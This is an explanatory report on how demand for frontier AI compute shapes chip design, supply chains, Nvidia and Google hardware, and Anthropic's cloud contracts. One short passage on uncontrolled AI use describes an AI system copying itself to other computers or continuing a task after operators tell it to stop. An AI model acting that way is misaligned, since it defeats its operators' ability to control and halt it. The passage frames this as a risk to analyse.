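# How demand for frontier AI compute drives new hardware, and what faster hardware does to risk

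## How training a frontier model creates demand for hardware

Frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, run on specialised processors that companies buy by the hundred thousand. These AI chips, or accelerators, multiply and add large blocks of numbers in parallel, very fast. The best-known ones descend from graphics processors (GPUs). Nvidia, the American company that designs them, still leads the market, but demand has grown large enough to pay for rival designs from Google, Amazon, start-ups and the AI developers themselves. Governments in the United States, China and Britain also support the field. Faster and cheaper chips change who can build or run a powerful model, and how easily others can monitor it.

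*What you need to know about AI chips*, from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, reports that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Nvidia's chips made up about half of the units and over 66% of the computing capacity. Leading AI companies spend more than half of their money on computing, whether they buy chips or rent time on them. Epoch AI puts the share between 54% and 62% at the companies that publish enough data to tell.

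### Training, inference and the FLOP

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with a piece of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Training sets the parameters using trillions of tokens of text. The computer compares each of the model's predictions with the token that actually follows, then works backwards through the model and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After training, the computer runs the model with its parameters fixed to produce answers or, in an AI agent, actions. This is called inference. A developer pays for a training run once and for inference every time somebody uses the model.

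The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation (an addition, say, or a multiplication) on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a run, while FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of a chip. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from AI training, uses a rule of thumb that OpenAI researchers introduced in 2020:

training compute ≈ c × parameters × training tokens

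The constant c is usually about 6, because each token takes roughly two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. For these models, only the active parameters count in the rule.

In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. At roughly 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that comes to about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP. They also trained a mixture of experts with 7 billion parameters on the same text. Only about 1 billion of those parameters are active for any token, so the estimated total is about the same.

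The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip often used as a standard for comparison, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s in a common 16-bit format. At that rate, one H100 would need about 16,000 years to complete the run, and 100,000 would need about two months. In practice it would take longer, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

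### Why the chips need fast links and fast memory

Developers have therefore spread each run over more and more chips. Google used 800 GPUs for one of its largest systems in 2016, and Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 in 2024, according to Rahman in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs, with 400,000 more on the way.

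Chips that share a training run each work on a slice of the text or of the model, and they must combine their results at every step before any of them can continue. Their arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, notes that the bandwidth between chips often determines whether one model can feasibly be split across them. Good links and careful software can keep the lost time small. When Vooturi and colleagues moved their largest model from 384 GPU tiles (a tile is half of one Intel chip) to 12,288, they kept about 90% efficiency, so 32 times the hardware did about 29 times the work. However, they used Aurora, a supercomputer built for this sort of job.

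Memory matters even more, above all in inference. To write one token of an answer, a chip has to fetch every active parameter from memory, but it performs only a couple of operations with each, so fetching takes up almost all the time. Operators can answer many users in one batch so that a single fetch serves all of them, but the system must also hold working data for each conversation. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that this data can grow as large as the model itself and concludes that memory limits language-model hardware more than arithmetic does. Fetching a number from outside the processor also uses about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from within.

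Chipmakers respond with high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of fast memory packaged beside the processor. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, more than double the 141 on the older H200, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs more than a single B300 can hold. It takes up 400 gigabytes before it serves any users, so inference also has to be split across linked chips. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, call the situation a crisis. They cite projections that yearly sales of inference chips will grow four- to sixfold within five to eight years, and they argue that the cost of inference determines whether AI is economically viable.

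### Fivefold growth, and what has to supply it

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% range 4 to 6), or roughly 10,000-fold in all, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

Chips have improved far more slowly. Price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar of hardware buys, has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, by the estimate of Epoch AI. That is a factor of 2^(1/2.5), or about 1.3 a year. (Comparing two flagship chips makes progress look quicker: the H100 cost six times as much as Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and did seventeen times as much computation per dollar.) Divide one rate by the other:

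5 / 1.3 ≈ 3.8

A developer with a flat budget could thus train a model with 1.3 times as much compute each year. To use 5 times as much, it has to make up the remaining factor of 3.8 by using more chips, running them for longer, or computing with numbers that have fewer bits. More chips and longer runs both cost money, so training costs should rise by nearly that factor each year. Epoch AI estimates that they have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year.

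A newer measure from Epoch AI shows faster improvement. It tracks how much performance the average dollar bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, and finds growth of 49% a year, with a range of 36% to 66%. Using that figure, the remainder falls to about 3.4. But the measure covers only three years, and price-performance barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The measure also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, which makes them look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer. By either measure, better value per dollar accounts for at most a quarter of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale.

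Longer runs have supplied much of the rest. Epoch AI split the growth since 2018 into the number of chips per run (up 1.69 times a year), the length of the run (1.53 times) and the speed of each chip (1.41 times). The three factors multiply, so their shares come from logarithms, and the share of run length is

ln 1.53 / (ln 1.69 + ln 1.53 + ln 1.41) ≈ 0.43 / 1.29 ≈ 1/3

Developers are running out of room to increase training compute by lengthening runs. To finish a model by a given date, a run lasting T years has to start T years earlier, with the chips and algorithms of that day, while a later start would allow better ones. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, the useful work done by the deadline is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about 3-fold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold.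 Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months.

Estimates of the limit on a training run's length range from 6 to 14 months. The length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and on that trend they would reach the limit around May 2027 (August 2025 to September 2029). The calculation leaves out growing budgets because a developer can add newly bought chips during a run.

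Shorter numbers offer even less. Halving the bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's throughput, and common formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Going from 32 to 4 takes three halvings, a one-time gain of about eightfold. Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink the formats further.

The rest of the growth has to come from using more chips. If chips keep getting 1.41 times faster each year, fivefold annual growth in training compute requires about 2.5 times as many chips per run each year while runs are still lengthening, and about 3.5 times as many once they stop. World production is growing more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises about 2.5 times a year, including the improvement in each chip. Frontier developers can grow faster than total production for a while by taking a larger share of it, since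 most AI computing capacity is still outside the top labs. Once their share is large, Epoch AI argues, their growth will depend on total production, and capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

Anyone facing those costs has a strong motive to pay for a chip that does the same work for less money, as long as they will use enough of the chips to recover the design cost.

### Why one slow supplier raises everyone's prices

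Even buyers with enough money may struggle to get more chips, because production depends on a few companies. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design chips but don't own the factories that make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, prints nearly all of the leading designs onto silicon wafers. Three memory makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply most of the high-bandwidth memory and ship it to TSMC, which joins memory and processor in a step called advanced packaging. TSMC and the memory makers depend on toolmakers. The hardest of these to replace is ASML, in the Netherlands, the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that pattern the finest features on a chip. Huawei relies on a separate Chinese supply chain because American export controls cut it off from TSMC.

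A finished chip needs every one of these inputs, so the scarcest one limits output. If TSMC can package a million chips but memory makers can supply only enough for 600,000, only 600,000 can be built. A buyer willing to pay $30,000 for a complete chip will pay well over the usual price for the missing memory, because the other parts are useless without it. New factories take years to build, so until they open, the scarce input goes to the buyers who will pay the most.

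TSMC's packaging lines were the main constraint on supply in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI, but memory became the main constraint as TSMC expanded those lines. The four big American chip designers increased their spending on components from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. By the end of 2025, memory made up two-thirds of the component cost of an AI chip. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the ASML machines to go in them.

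Processor wafers were easier to get at first. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 those four designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor wafers. Phone and computer makers bought much of the rest, and an AI company can get more wafers by outbidding them. Almost nobody else buys the packaging and memory, so to get more of those it has to wait for new capacity. By 2026 wafers had become scarce too, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, names those from TSMC's 3-nanometre process as one of the biggest constraints.

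TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in June 2026 that power, chip capacity, equipment and upstream suppliers were all bottlenecks (Chen, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain*). TSMC's demand for factory equipment nearly doubled in six months amid a shortage of tools (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months*), and the company was reportedly considering a 20% rise in its packaging prices (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). The companies that make memory for AI chips also make it for phones, cars and game consoles, and Epoch AI found that AI demand pushed up prices in all of those industries in 2025.

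### What "uncontrolled AI use" means

Better hardware affects risk because it lowers the price of AI compute, giving access to people who couldn't afford it before. "Uncontrolled AI use" covers three situations, which depend on hardware in different ways.

One risk is that people build a powerful model without oversight from a regulator or outside evaluator, perhaps without anyone else knowing the project exists. The main barrier is the cost of training, which falls quickly for any fixed level of ability. Epoch AI uses rates of improvement of 3 times a year for algorithms and 1.35 times a year for hardware, which together cut the cost about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $6 million in two years. The algorithmic rate is uncertain (the range is 2 to 6 times a year), but even the low end is a concern for laws that rely on compute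 thresholds, the amounts of training compute above which a developer takes on legal duties.

Another risk is misuse of a model that already exists. The user may have downloaded it, stolen it or paid for an account. Someone else has already paid to train the model, and a handful of chips may be enough to run it. Strong models soon become free to download. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

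The last is that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes, for instance by copying itself to other computers or by continuing a task after they have told it to stop. This can happen without anyone intending harm. The system still needs hardware to run on, so the risk depends on how much computing capacity it can reach, how well the owners guard that capacity, and how many copies fit on each chip.

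## Nvidia's graphics processors and when a specialised chip pays

Until about 2012, most researchers trained neural networks on central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run ordinary software. A CPU is good at long chains of varied instructions, where each step depends on the one before. Training a neural network, by contrast, repeats the same multiplication and addition over huge tables of numbers, and most of the results don't depend on each other.

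Graphics processors already worked that way, because drawing a frame of a video game means computing millions of pixels at once. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) compares an Intel server CPU with Nvidia's P100 GPU. The CPU handles 28 calculations in parallel and the P100 handles 3,584, at about a third of the clock speed. The count of 28 leaves out the CPU's vector units, which process several numbers per step, so the real gap in arithmetic is smaller. The P100 also reads memory almost ten times as fast, though each request takes longer. By Nvidia's own figures, GPUs ran a plasma physics program 5 times as fast as CPUs, and the image-recognition network AlexNet more than 35 times as fast.

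AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs, with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's best entry. AlexNet's developers trained it on two Nvidia gaming cards. Also in 2012, a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later other researchers did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs (Hooker, 2020, *The Hardware Lottery*).

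By 2012 most computers had contained a GPU for years, but few people used one for anything except graphics, because GPUs were so hard to program. Nvidia had made this easier in 2007 with CUDA, a set of programming tools for its GPUs. Sales to gamers had also paid for the chips' design, so AI researchers in 2012 got a very good specialised processor without Nvidia having to recover that cost from them.

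### What Nvidia added for AI

Later GPUs have units built mainly for neural networks. In 2017 Nvidia introduced the tensor core, a circuit that multiplies small blocks of numbers in one instruction. Multiplying two 4-by-4 tables takes 64 multiplications. Ordinary cores fetch two numbers for each multiplication, 128 in all, while a tensor core loads the 32 numbers in the two tables once and uses each four times. It therefore uses less time and energy moving data, and more of the chip can do arithmetic.

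Nvidia also added support for shorter numbers and built faster links between GPUs so that many could work on one model. The table uses Nvidia's specifications and gives each chip's peak speed in its fastest floating-point format, in petaFLOP/s (10^15 operations a second).

| Chip | First shipped | Peak speed (petaFLOP/s) | Bits per number | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
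| P100 | 2016 | 0.02 | 16 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| A100 | 2020 | 0.3 | 16 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| H100 | 2022 | 2 | 8 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| B200 | 2024 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 35 | 4 | 19.2 | 3 |

Peak speed rose about 1,650-fold in ten years, while memory bandwidth rose 26-fold and link bandwidth 19-fold. That is one reason chips now spend so much time waiting for data.

A good part of the 1,650-fold speedup comes from shorter numbers. At 16 bits, Nvidia rates Rubin at 4 petaFLOP/s, about 190 times the P100. Going from 16 bits to 4 multiplies the speed by another nine. Epoch AI's rule of thumb, that halving the bits doubles the speed, would give only a factor of four. Rubin gains more because Nvidia chose to devote more of the chip to the short formats, making it more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

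Chips process shorter numbers faster because a multiplier for them takes up much less silicon and the same wires carry more of them per second. Shorter numbers also lose information, since four bits can represent only 16 values. To compensate, Nvidia's 4-bit format stores an extra 8-bit scale factor for every block of 16 numbers, which raises the average storage to 4.5 bits per number. Training is harder than inference at this precision. If a format can store only steps of 0.5, an adjustment of 0.01 to a parameter rounds away to nothing, so developers keep a copy of the parameters in a longer format and add the small changes to that. A 2-bit format could represent only four values, and the scale factors would offset more of the saving.

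The H100's seventeenfold gain over the P100 in computation per dollar comes partly from the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. By Epoch AI's figures, the price rose about sixfold, from $5,700 to $34,000, so each H100 does roughly 100 times as much computation as a P100. That is about what the table shows for a P100 at 16 bits and an H100 at 8. With both chips at 16 bits, the H100 is about 47 times as fast, and the gain per dollar is closer to eightfold. Buyers who could use 8-bit numbers got the full seventeenfold gain, but about half of it came from halving the number of bits, which Nvidia can do only once or twice more.

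A more general worry is that such tricks will run out. Andrews's lecture slides, *The Decline of GPT's and Feasibility of Specialization*, summarise a 2019 paper in which Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that the first chip specialised for a task gives a large jump in performance, and that later versions owe most of their improvement to better transistors. Rubin doesn't fit this pattern very well so far. It has 336 billion transistors, 1.6 times as many as Blackwell, but Nvidia gets 3.5 times the speed in 4-bit training. Part of that gain came from favouring 4-bit arithmetic, though, and number formats have little further to shrink.

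### Nvidia in late 2026

Rubin is Nvidia's newest AI chip, and the company sells it mostly in racks of 72 that work as a single machine. Nvidia projects that these racks can train a 10-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell would need and run inference at a tenth of the cost. Nvidia chose the workloads for these projections. Some specifications are also lower than Nvidia first announced, with memory bandwidth down from 22 terabytes a second to 19.2.

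Nvidia's Rubin systems brought in $20 billion in their first quarter on sale (Shilov, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). The company's total revenue for the quarter doubled from a year earlier, and data centres accounted for about 93% of it (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). The games business, which once paid for chip design, now brings in a small share of revenue. Co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November, but his interim successor, Colette Kress, raised the forecast for revenue growth in the next fiscal year from 70% to 75% (Wheatley, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, 2026).

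The schedule for Rubin's successor is less certain. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, reports SemiAnalysis's finding that circuit board problems have delayed the successor's rack. In July Nvidia said its roadmap was intact, and Huang promised "giant amounts" of Rubin systems but did not address the delay, as Shilov notes in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (2026).

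Rivals should care most about Nvidia's gross margin, which was 74.8% in the latest quarter. Nvidia keeps about $75 of every $100 that customers pay, after the cost of producing the goods. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make and sells for $33,000 to $42,000 in the usual server configuration. A company that buys hundreds of thousands of them therefore has reason to consider designing its own chip.

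### How many chips a special design has to sell

Thompson and Spanuth built a simple model of that decision for the case they had in mind, a specialised chip competing with CPUs. It uses these quantities:

- S, how many times as fast the specialised chip is as the general chip on sale at the same time
- λ, the yearly improvement of general chips in performance per dollar
- F, the fixed cost of designing the specialised chip ($30 million, using an older manufacturing process)
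- k, the cost of making one chip of either kind ($50)
- m, the number of years a user keeps a general chip (4)
- N, the number of specialised chips sold

The maker of a specialised chip has to recover F from N customers, so each chip costs k + F/N. For general chips, fixed costs per unit are about as large as manufacturing costs, which makes 2k. If both sellers add the same markup, the price of one specialised chip buys (k + F/N) / 2k general chips. A user who buys those one after another, and keeps each for m years, has computing for T years:

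T = m × (k + F/N) / 2k

Over those T years the specialised chip keeps working at speed S. The general chips start at speed 1 and get better with each replacement. Treating the improvement as continuous, with r = ln(1 + λ), their average speed is (e^(rT) − 1) / rT. The two options are equal when

S = (e^(rT) − 1) / rT

For a given S and λ, this equation fixes T. Rearranging the first one then gives the break-even volume:

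N = F / (k × (2T/m − 1))

If a specialised chip is 100 times as fast as a CPU and CPUs improve by 48% a year, as they did from 2000 to 2004, T is 16.5 years and N is 30,000,000 / (50 × 7.26), or about 83,000 chips. Thompson and Spanuth repeat the calculation for 8% a year, the official American estimate for 2008 to 2013.

| Speed-up | Break-even at 48% a year | T | Break-even at 8% a year | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
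| 100-fold | 83,000 chips | 17 years | 15,000 chips | 84 years |
| 10-fold | 167,000 chips | 9 years | 27,000 chips | 47 years |
| 2-fold | 1,000,000 chips | 3 years | 81,000 chips | 16 years |

The formulas reproduce all six volumes to within 4%. Slower progress in CPUs cuts the volume needed for a specialised chip to pay off, because the chip stays faster than CPUs for longer. In the early 2000s, a chip that was twice as fast as a CPU fell behind within two years, but if CPUs improve by 8% a year, it stays ahead for nine years.

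The values of T show that the model is unrealistic at small volumes. With only 15,000 buyers, each chip carries $2,000 of design cost and is about 20 times as expensive as a CPU, so it has to outlast about 20 CPUs in a row, which takes 84 years. Epoch AI found a median of only 3.9 years between the release of a leading AI chip and the last frontier model trained on it. The 8% rate of CPU improvement is also on the low side. On a standard speed test, CPUs still improved by 22% a year after 2005, and at that rate the break-even volume for a twofold speed-up is about 280,000 chips. These problems don't change the direction of the argument, but they make the small volumes in the table less reliable.

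### The same calculation with today's costs

Nvidia's GPU is now the "general" chip that a new AI chip has to beat. Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware improves by 35% to 49% a year, which is nearly as fast as CPUs improved in their best years. The slowdown in CPU improvement that Thompson and Spanuth describe helped GPUs displace CPUs, but it is much less help to a company trying to displace GPUs.

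The scale has changed. Designers rarely publish the design cost of a single chip, so the figure used here is an assumed $1 billion, more than twelve times the $80 million that Thompson and Spanuth give for a leading-edge chip in 2018. (Nvidia's operating expenses, $9.2 billion in the latest quarter, cover all its products as well as sales and administration.) With a manufacturing cost of $6,400 and a 35% rate of improvement, the formula gives a break-even volume of about 143,000 chips for a twofold speed-up and 31,000 for a tenfold one. A $1 billion design cost adds $2,500 per chip when spread over 400,000 chips, the number of Blackwell GPUs that OpenAI was waiting for. Few customers buy on this scale, but they dominate the market. Epoch AI estimates that five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

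Two of the model's assumptions also fail in a data centre. The operator can buy general chips side by side and doesn't have to use them one after another, so it can compare the cost of a given amount of speed on the day of purchase. And the markups differ, because a company that makes chips for its own use doesn't pay Nvidia's margin. If p is the price of Nvidia's chip, the custom one pays when (k + F/N) / S is less than p, or

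N > F / (S × p − k)

At a price of $35,000, a custom chip as fast as Nvidia's breaks even at about 35,000 units. One half as fast needs 90,000, and one a fifth as fast needs 1.7 million. A chip with less than about 18% of Nvidia's speed never breaks even.

Half the GPU's speed is a fair guess for a first attempt at a specialised chip. Hooker estimates that a new chip takes two to three years to develop, and at 35% a year Nvidia's performance per dollar doubles in about that time. A team that aims to match the GPU now on sale will therefore finish with a chip that offers about half the performance per dollar of the GPU it has to compete with.

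This calculation still understates the cost of the custom chip. A slower chip needs more racks, links and electricity for the same work, and a design may fail. There is also the cost of software. Thompson and Spanuth assume that rewriting code for a new processor costs $11 a line, or about $500 million for a program the size of Microsoft Office. Since N is proportional to F, an extra $500 million would raise each of these volumes by half. Nvidia could also cut its price. If it charged $15,000 per GPU, the half-speed chip would need to sell about 900,000 units to break even, and Nvidia's price would still be more than twice its manufacturing cost. A company that starts a chip project is therefore betting partly on Nvidia's margin staying high for several years. Even if the margin falls, the threat of a custom chip may get the company a better price on GPUs.

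### The hardware lottery

The calculation takes S as given, but a chip's speed depends on what people run on it. Hooker calls this difficulty the hardware lottery, in which a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example of an idea that failed at first and later succeeded. Researchers had the main training method, backpropagation, by the 1980s, and had combined it with image-recognition networks by 1989. The field took more than two decades to accept that deep networks worked, and Hooker blames this largely on CPUs, which were bad at multiplying large tables of numbers. Several groups built special hardware for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but none of it lasted, because there was no consumer market to spread the design cost over. The field eventually used graphics processors,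 which already existed for video games.

Hooker argues that specialised AI chips now hold back other ideas, as CPUs once held back neural networks. Capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to handle rotated objects better, run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and Google's TPUs. A researcher who tries one gets slow experiments and weak results, and moves on. Chip designers then see no demand for hardware that would suit capsule networks. This also makes it harder for a company with an unusual chip to compete, because customers will test the chip on models that other people developed on GPUs, and its measured S will be lower than it would be on models developed for it. Hooker concedes that it is hard to test what would have happened on different hardware, and capsule networks may simply not be very good.

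The hardware lottery may still be going on, because although there are more chip designers than in 2020, their main products are much alike. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei into H100-equivalents by counting 8-bit operations per second. This works reasonably well because all of these chips are built to multiply matrices at low precision.

Scientific computing shows the pressure more directly. Simulations of weather or molecules often need 64-bit numbers, and Nvidia's speed on ordinary 64-bit arithmetic went from 34 trillion operations a second on Hopper to 40 trillion on Blackwell, then 33 trillion on Rubin. Nvidia points out that many such programs are limited by memory speed, so extra arithmetic would not help them. For matrix calculations, its software imitates 64-bit precision by making several passes through the low-precision units,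 and reaches 200 trillion operations a second. Scientists whose problems fit that form can benefit from hardware that AI companies paid for. The others get less out of each new generation, though *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a version of Rubin for science, due in 2028, with nearly twice as many general-purpose cores.

New kinds of model also get adopted. Nvidia's own Nemotron 3.5 Super VL is partly based on Mamba-2, an alternative to the Transformer design that most language models use. The original Mamba processed text in a way that tensor cores could not speed up. To make Mamba-2 suit the chips, its inventors, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, reworked the calculation so that most of it became matrix multiplication.

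Chips unlike GPUs have made the most progress in inference, where memory is the bottleneck and a different layout can greatly speed up existing models. Nvidia now sells a chip from its deal with the start-up Groq alongside Rubin, and in December 2026 it agreed to pair its GPUs with the wafer-sized processors of Cerebras, according to 杨 (2026), in *英伟达在华盛顿GTC发布多项突破*. These chips mostly run models that others trained on GPUs or TPUs. A chip that suits only some other kind of model is of little use until somebody trains a good one, and nearly everyone who could afford to train one has already bought hardware for matrix multiplication.

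## Google's TPU and the contracts that finance it

Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is the main alternative to Nvidia's GPUs for training large models. Google started the project in 2013 after forecasting that its data centres would need about twice as much computing power if people used voice search for three minutes a day and neural networks recognised the speech. Meeting that demand with CPUs would have been very expensive. Google had considered specialised chips since 2006, but the few programs that would have benefited could run on spare servers for almost nothing. Jouppi and colleagues (2017), who built the chip, give this account in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*.

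Google's engineers aimed for the TPU to beat GPUs tenfold on performance per dollar. They took 15 months to design, build and deploy the chip, finishing in 2015. Unlike most companies that consider making a chip, Google was its own customer, so it could be fairly sure of using enough chips to recover the design cost.

The first TPU could only run models that had already been trained. It used 8-bit whole numbers, which are precise enough to run many trained networks but too coarse for ordinary training. It also left out most of the circuits that let CPUs and GPUs handle many kinds of program, because those circuits make response times vary and Google's users were waiting for answers. On one network, where nearly every request had to finish within about 7 milliseconds, the TPU handled 225,000 requests a second, compared with 13,461 for Nvidia's K80 GPU and 5,482 for an Intel CPU.

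The K80 was already ageing when Google published these results. Nvidia replied that its newer P40 ran twice as many inferences as the TPU under a 10-millisecond limit, though it drew 250 watts compared with the TPU's 75.

### How a systolic array multiplies

The core of the TPU is a systolic array, a grid of small multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbours at every tick of the chip's clock. The chip first loads one parameter into each cell, where it stays. Inputs then enter from the left and move one cell to the right per tick. Each cell multiplies the input by its parameter, adds the running total from the cell above, and passes the new total down. Finished sums come out at the bottom.

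As an example, a two-by-two grid of cells holds the parameters 1 and 2 in its top row and 3 and 4 in its bottom row. The inputs are the pairs (5, 6) and (7, 8). The first number of each pair enters the top row, and the second enters the bottom row one tick later, so that it meets the total coming down from above.

| Tick | Top left (holds 1) | Top right (holds 2) | Bottom left (holds 3) | Bottom right (holds 4) |
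|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 6 × 3 + 5 = 23 | |
| 3 | | 7 × 2 = 14 | 8 × 3 + 7 = 31 | 6 × 4 + 10 = 34 |
| 4 | | | | 8 × 4 + 14 = 46 |

The product is (23, 34) and (31, 46). Like Nvidia's tensor core, the array uses each number it reads more than once (here twice), and the saving grows with the grid. The first TPU had 256 rows and 256 columns, so each input took part in 256 multiplications after a single read. With 65,536 cells, two operations per cell and 700 million ticks a second, it reached

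65,536 × 2 × 700,000,000 ≈ 92 trillion operations a second

The array is this fast only when it is full. In the example, half of the cells are idle on average because data takes time to spread across the grid and drain out. In general, n rows of input take n + 2N − 2 ticks to pass through an array with N rows and N columns, and each cell works for n of those ticks. With N = 256, the cells are busy a third of the time for 256 rows of input and 95% of the time for 10,000 rows. The TPU hides some of the delay by loading the next parameters while it finishes using the current ones.

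Awkward sizes also waste capacity. A 300-by-300 table of parameters needs four 256-by-256 blocks and fills only 34% of their cells. Model designers who use TPUs therefore have a reason to choose sizes that fit, a small case of the hardware lottery that Hooker describes.

Memory was a bigger problem for the first TPU. The chip could fetch 34 billion parameters a second from memory, but its array could do 46 trillion multiplications in that time. To keep the array busy, the chip had to use each parameter about 1,350 times per fetch. Four of Google's six test programs reused parameters too little, so memory speed limited them. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the K80's memory would have tripled the speed the TPU reached in practice.

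### From an internal chip to systems that rivals rent

Training a model takes more memory than running one, because the computer has to store the results of every layer until the backward pass has used them. It also needs a finer number format. Google's second TPU, from 2017, had high-bandwidth memory and links to other TPUs. It also introduced bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers the same range as a 32-bit number but keeps only two or three significant digits, which is enough for most of the arithmetic in training.

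Google linked 256 of these chips into one machine, then 4,096 of the fourth generation and 9,216 of the seventh, Ironwood, which came out in 2025. In the larger machines, each chip connects directly to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, so the chips can combine their results by passing them around rings. A full Ironwood machine peaks at about 4.25 × 10^19 operations a second with 8-bit numbers. At that rate, it would take 136 days to do as much arithmetic as Grok 4's training run.

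In 2018 Google began renting TPUs to other companies through its cloud business. Its biggest outside customer is Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million TPUs. Six months later Anthropic (2026) announced that it had signed up for several gigawatts more TPU capacity, starting in 2027. Broadcom, an American chip company, is part of that deal. Tom's Hardware explains that Google owns the TPU's architecture and software, Broadcom turns the architecture into a design that a factory can make, and TSMC makes the chips. Broadcom does similar work for OpenAI.

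Google has reasons to sell to a rival, since each extra chip helps pay for the design and Google owns part of Anthropic. The arrangement is riskier for Anthropic. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that its cloud suppliers could put their own computing needs first and learn about its business from what it buys. Anthropic has spent years on software that moves its work between TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, partly so that it doesn't depend on any one of them.

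### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to describe its contracts to investors. It reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, in its *S-1/A-2*, the prospectus amendment of 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It owes $70.7 billion of that in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

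A single total combines commitments that are not equally binding, and the minimums are the firmest. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimums of at least $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic owes these amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference.

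The agreements with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are much looser. Anthropic can spend up to $120.5 billion on Nvidia-based capacity, or about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is running. But either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay the full monthly rate for at most seven months from December 2026, a total of about $22 billion, which is less than a fifth of the maximum.

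| Supplier or contract | Amount | Kind of sum | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google cloud, to 2033 | $121.3 billion | Minimum | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon, to 2036 | $110.0 billion | Minimum | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft, to 2033 | $44.9 billion | Minimum | After a breach, or for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
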